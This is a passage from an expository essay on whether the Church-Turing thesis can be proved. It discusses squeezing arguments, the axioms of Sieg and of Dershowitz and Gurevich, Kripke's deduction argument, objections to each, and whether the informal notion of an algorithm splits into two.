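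Moving from the first level to the second required choices that could have been made differently. Smith thinks that moving from the second to the third may require no such choices, because the second notion, though informal, may already determine exactly which functions are calculable. Shapiro does not consider proof hopeless either. Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, quote his remark that "we can and do prove theses a lot like CT [the Church-Turing thesis]".

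Smith's division fits the earlier disputes fairly well. The same functions are calculable whether or not a clerk may toss coins, choose the order of the work or use a whole sheet of paper. The disputes whose outcome does affect which functions count as calculable, such as Hermann's and Péter's, are about which second-level notion to adopt.

### Squeezing

How could one prove that an informal notion has exact boundaries? Georg Kreisel showed a way in a 1967 paper that *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) identifies as the standard source. His example was logical validity. Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, explains it for first-order arguments, where an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, whatever things there are and however we interpret the names and predicates. This is informal because it does not say how large a collection of things we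 may consider. Now compare three classes of arguments:

- *P*: those with a proof in a standard formal system
- *V*: those that are valid in the informal sense
- *N*: those for which no interpretation in the natural numbers makes the premises true and the conclusion false

Every argument in *P* is in *V*, because each rule of the system preserves truth. Every argument in *V* is in *N*, because a counterexample among the numbers is a counterexample. And the usual proof of Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every argument in *N* is in *P*. Writing ⊆ for "is included in", we get

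*P* ⊆ *V* ⊆ *N* ⊆ *P*

so all three classes are the same. Nobody had to decide how large a collection may be. The same trick fails for "tall". Men over seven feet are tall, and tall men are over five feet, but many men over five feet are not over seven.

Smith (2010), in *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again*, applies this strategy to total functions of one natural number. Let *R* be the recursive functions, *E* the effectively calculable ones, and *K* those that one can calculate by a very general kind of procedure that Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Uspenskii described in the 1950s. Smith argues that

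*R* ⊆ *E* ⊆ *K* ⊆ *R*

Mendelson's easy half gives *R* ⊆ *E*. A procedure of Kolmogorov and Uspenskii's kind meets these conditions:

- There are finitely many kinds of symbol.
- The workspace is a finite network of cells connected by labelled arrows, with a limit on how many arrows leave a cell.
- Each step replaces one patch of the network, of limited size, with another. It may change the symbols, the cells and the arrows, but leaves the rest of the network alone.
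- The next patch is within a fixed distance of the last one.
- Finitely many instructions determine every step.

Turing's tape has a fixed shape, but people insert extra pages and throw old ones away. In a network, a clerk who has left out a line can insert a new cell and redirect an arrow, whereas on a tape the clerk would have to shift everything after the gap. The limits can also be as large as we like, so a patch might be the size of a galaxy. This is harmless because *K* may include too much at this stage, as long as it leaves nothing out.

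The last inclusion, *K* ⊆ *R*, is a theorem. Since everything is finite, we can code each state of the network as a number. Let *s*(*n*, *j*) be the code of the state after *j* steps on the input *n*, or 0 if the procedure has already stopped. This function is primitive recursive. We find the value for *n* by searching for the first *j* such that *s*(*n*, *j* + 1) = 0 and reading the answer off *s*(*n*, *j*).

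The remaining premise is *E* ⊆ *K*, that every effectively calculable function has a procedure of this kind. Smith defends it by asking which condition an effective method could violate. A clerk of fixed capacity could not carry out a method with infinitely many symbols or with steps of unlimited size. This defence is strong if effective methods are by definition methods for such a clerk, as Rogers said, but it would not persuade someone with a different notion in mind.

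*In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis* rejects some of Smith's assumptions. Selmer Bringsjord, who co-wrote it, thinks the thesis is false as well as unprovable. He and Konstantine Arkoudas had argued that people can effectively decide whether a story is interesting, although no Turing machine can. Smith replies that being able to tell this is different from following an algorithm. People who judge stories, like Enderton's brilliant mathematician, have no instructions to give the clerk.

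### Sieg's axioms

Wilfried Sieg turned Turing's description of the clerk into axioms. He represents each state of a calculation as a finite set, whose members are basic objects or finite sets of the same kind. Boker and Dershowitz summarize the main requirements, which in simpler terms are:

- Each state contains exactly one largest part that matches one of finitely many patterns.
- A fixed rule replaces this part with a new one.
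- The next state consists of the new part and everything that was outside the old one.

When the clerk adds 1 to a binary numeral and has reached 101′0 with the note "carry", the next step depends only on the ticked 1, the square to its left and the note. The rule changes the 1 to 0 and moves the tick. The other digits stay as they are, and even a million of them would make no difference to this step.

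Sieg proved that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that satisfies his axioms. The informal premise is that the axioms describe every calculation a person can do by rote. Sieg presents the result as a theorem about which systems Turing machines can represent, though some readers regard it as a proof of the thesis. Boker and Dershowitz point out that he allows "suitable" ways of representing numbers without saying which ones are suitable. Rescorla would press this point, since he thinks an account of calculating with signs becomes circular when extended to numbers.

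### Dershowitz and Gurevich's axioms

Dershowitz and Gurevich wanted to cover methods that do not work with marks on paper. *Basic interactive algorithms* (Gurevich 2025) gives a version of Euclid's algorithm whose main instruction, if *b* is greater than 0, is to replace *a* with *b* and simultaneously replace *b* with the remainder when *a* is divided by *b*. Starting from *a* = 1071 and *b* = 462, one step gives *a* = 462 and *b* = 147. This counts as one step however many digits the numbers have.

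The first two postulates, that an algorithm goes through a sequence of states and that each state is a mathematical structure, restrict very little. The third is much more restrictive, because it requires each step to depend only on the values of a fixed, finite list of expressions. In Euclid's algorithm, for example, these are *a*, *b* and the remainder. Gurevich says that it took him years to find this postulate, and that he might have found it sooner if he had known of Kolmogorov's 1953 remark that the steps of an algorithm have a complexity limited in advance.

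The fourth postulate limits what an algorithm may start with. Dershowitz and Gurevich proved that any function of numbers computed by a procedure that satisfies the first three postulates and starts with only basic arithmetic is partial recursive. Boker and Dershowitz see some circularity in the fourth postulate, because Dershowitz and Gurevich used recursive functions to say what the procedure may start with. Boker and Dershowitz had published a version that avoids this in 2005. It allows only a finite amount of data at the start, apart from a domain whose elements each have exactly one name built up from given symbols. The two versions allow the same functions.

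This leaves the informal premise that every effective method, described at a suitable level of detail, satisfies the postulates. Gurevich thinks there is little doubt that effective methods satisfy the first three. Copeland objects that the proposition Dershowitz and Gurevich proved is not the one Church stated, because it does not mention effective calculability.

### Calculation as deduction

Saul Kripke's proof, published in 2013, resembles the second of Turing's arguments from 1936. Turing considered a rival definition that counts a sequence of digits as computable if first-order logic proves a statement giving each successive digit. He showed that this definition covers the same sequences as his own, because a machine can search through all the proofs. Church had made a similar argument for an unspecified logic and had to assume that its rules are recursive. Turing chose a particular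 logic, so he could describe the machine.

Kripke's version has four steps:

1. A calculation is a deduction. Its result follows logically from the instructions and the input.
2. One can express every step of a mathematical argument in first-order logic with identity. Logicians call this "Hilbert's thesis".
3. By Gödel's completeness theorem, the result therefore has a proof in first-order logic.
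4. A Turing machine can find this proof by searching.

The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the first step with two instructions: store 2 in *r*, then add 3 to the contents of *r*. Given ordinary arithmetic, it follows that *r* now contains 5. The Encyclopedia adds that we can describe how any instructions are carried out this way, including ones that no clerk could follow. This doesn't undermine the proof because, as with Smith's class *K*, a description that covers too many procedures still covers all the effective ones.

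The computer scientist Michael Rabin raised a more serious objection. Someone who doubts the Church-Turing thesis might believe in a stronger logic whose proofs a mechanical procedure can check but a Turing machine can't. That person would reject step 2.

Second-order logic, which also has quantifiers over properties, shows how much depends on this step. In second-order logic, finitely many axioms describe the natural numbers so completely that every true statement of arithmetic follows from them. Suppose the instruction is "write 1 if the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and 0 if it has none". The right answer then always follows from the instruction and the axioms, although no Turing machine can always find it. The proof breaks down at step 3, because second-order logic has no complete set of rules that a clerk could apply. (Hilbert considered second-order logic indispensable,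 so the name "Hilbert's thesis" is unfortunate.)

Kripke could answer that a clerk calculates a result only by reaching it through steps small enough to check, so it is not enough that the result follows from the instructions. This is a good answer, but it relies on the informal requirement that each step be simple enough to do by rote.

### A further thesis

Copeland argues that any proof of the thesis from axioms about effective calculability leaves open whether the axioms are a satisfactory account of that notion. The claim that they are is another unproved thesis, apparently of the same sort as the first, and only someone who accepts it will find the proof convincing.

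Defenders of these proofs answer that every proof relies on premises it does not prove. Mathematicians accept theorems proved from the axioms of set theory, although one can ask whether those axioms capture everything we mean by a set. The easy half of the identification also has informal premises, such as the premise that substituting one calculable function into another gives a calculable function.

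Copeland is right that no axiom system removes the appeal to intuition, but a proof can change what we need intuition for. It is much easier to judge whether a clerk working by rote takes in a limited amount of information at each step than to judge directly whether every calculable function is recursive. Someone who rejects the thesis after reading Smith or Sieg also has a more definite task, which is to describe an effective method that violates one of the conditions.

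In *Remarks on Church's Thesis*, Friedman (2016) says he has never seen a formulation of the thesis that amounts to more than a request for a striking theorem with unexpectedly weak conditions. He thinks the real discussion begins when people compare proposed proofs. The conditions have become weaker. Kolmogorov and Uspenskii dropped Turing's tape, and Smith notes that the proof still works if their fixed limits are allowed to grow during the calculation, provided the growth is primitive recursive.

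### Agreement among definitions

Most textbooks instead support the thesis by noting that Church, Turing, Post, Markov and others defined computability in very different terms, yet all their definitions cover the same functions. Robin Gandy called this the argument by confluence. Kleene also observed that every effectively calculable function anyone had examined was recursive, and so was every function obtained from such functions by a known method.

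Kreisel asked in 1965 what excludes "a systematic error". If several definitions are equivalent, either all of them are correct or none is. The danger is real, because the primitive recursive functions also have several quite different but equivalent definitions. They are the functions that a Turing machine can compute within a primitive recursive number of steps, and also the functions computed by simple programs in which the number of repetitions of every loop is fixed before the loop starts. All of these definitions leave out Ackermann's function, which is computable.

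Agreement among the definitions proves little by itself. It is better evidence when combined with the fact that the diagonal argument fails against the recursive functions, though it works against the primitive recursive ones. Even so, the definitions were not fully independent, because their inventors were all trying to describe how finite rules operate on finite expressions. If that idea left something out, all of them might have missed it. As Gandy said, some genius might one day establish "an entirely new sort of calculation".

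Arguments like Turing's and Smith's address Kreisel's worry more directly than a comparison of definitions does, because they start from what a clerk can do.

### One notion or two

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word *explication* for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one. Ladha and colleagues explain that the new concept should preserve the ordinary use of the old one while being more exact, fruitful and simple. Some explications are better than others, but a concept can have more than one good one. Carnap thought that "probability" had at least two ordinary uses, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, which need separate explications. Ladha and colleagues regard Turing's definition as an unusually successful explication, with no such split.

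De Benedetto (2021), in *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure*, argues that the informal notion does split. On this view, Sieg's axioms sharpen a notion that goes back to Turing, which De Benedetto calls *computorability*, while Dershowitz and Gurevich's axioms sharpen a notion that goes back to Kolmogorov, called *algorithmability*. Carnap's account of explication goes straight from a vague concept to an exact one. De Benedetto adds a step in between to show how the same vague concept could lead to two different exact ones.

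In Euclid's algorithm, replacing 1071 and 462 with 462 and 147 can be a single step for Dershowitz and Gurevich. For Sieg it must take many steps, since a person cannot take in arbitrarily long numbers at a glance. The two systems therefore differ on what a step is and which descriptions are complete methods, but not on which functions are calculable.

This is a problem for Gödel's claim that Turing's definition is "both correct and unique", if he meant that there is only one sharp concept of a procedure. It doesn't affect the Church-Turing thesis, which is only about functions. Both notions lead to the recursive functions, and a negative answer to the Entscheidungsproblem follows from either.

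### Algorithms beyond the classical kind

Computer scientists now use the word "algorithm" for procedures that toss coins, respond to a user or operate on quantum bits. Peter Shor, who discovered a quantum algorithm for factoring numbers, objected that Dershowitz and Gurevich's axioms cover neither probabilistic nor quantum computation, and concluded that they are false in the real world. Gurevich replied that the axioms were meant to describe only what he calls classical algorithms, which are deterministic. He distinguished the logicians' thesis about these algorithms from a much more ambitious one about everything physically computable.

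He also shows how to describe the newer algorithms in terms of the old ones. His example is an ancient construction for drawing a tangent to a circle from a point outside it:

1. Find the midpoint between the outside point and the centre of the circle.
2. Draw a second circle around this midpoint, passing through the outside point.
3. Choose one of the two points where the circles meet.
4. Draw a line through it and the outside point.

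Step 3 does not specify which point to choose. Gurevich treats the choice as a question to an outside source, or *oracle*, and everything else as an ordinary deterministic algorithm. The algorithm must query the oracle only once for this choice, because a second query may return the other point. Coin tosses and the operations of a quantum circuit can be treated the same way.

One can also widen the notion of an algorithm, as mathematicians widened the notion of a number from the positive integers to the real and complex numbers. In an earlier paper, Gurevich wrote that the general notion is still evolving and may never stop doing so. This does not make the older notion uncertain, although it resembles open texture. The introduction of complex numbers, for example, did not refute the theorem that no real number has a square of −1.

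Some mathematicians disputed the meaning of "effectively calculable" between the 1930s and the 1950s, although Gurevich says that it was not in dispute. Péter and Heyting questioned whether every recursive function should be called effectively calculable, and Kalmár wanted to drop the requirement that one set of instructions work for every argument. Kalmár also thought that effective calculability should never get an exact definition, because what the term covers "cannot cease to change" as mathematics develops. If we drop the requirement of a single set of instructions, he may be right, since mathematicians keep finding new methods of proof. If we keep it, a new proof can only show that a function was already calculable.
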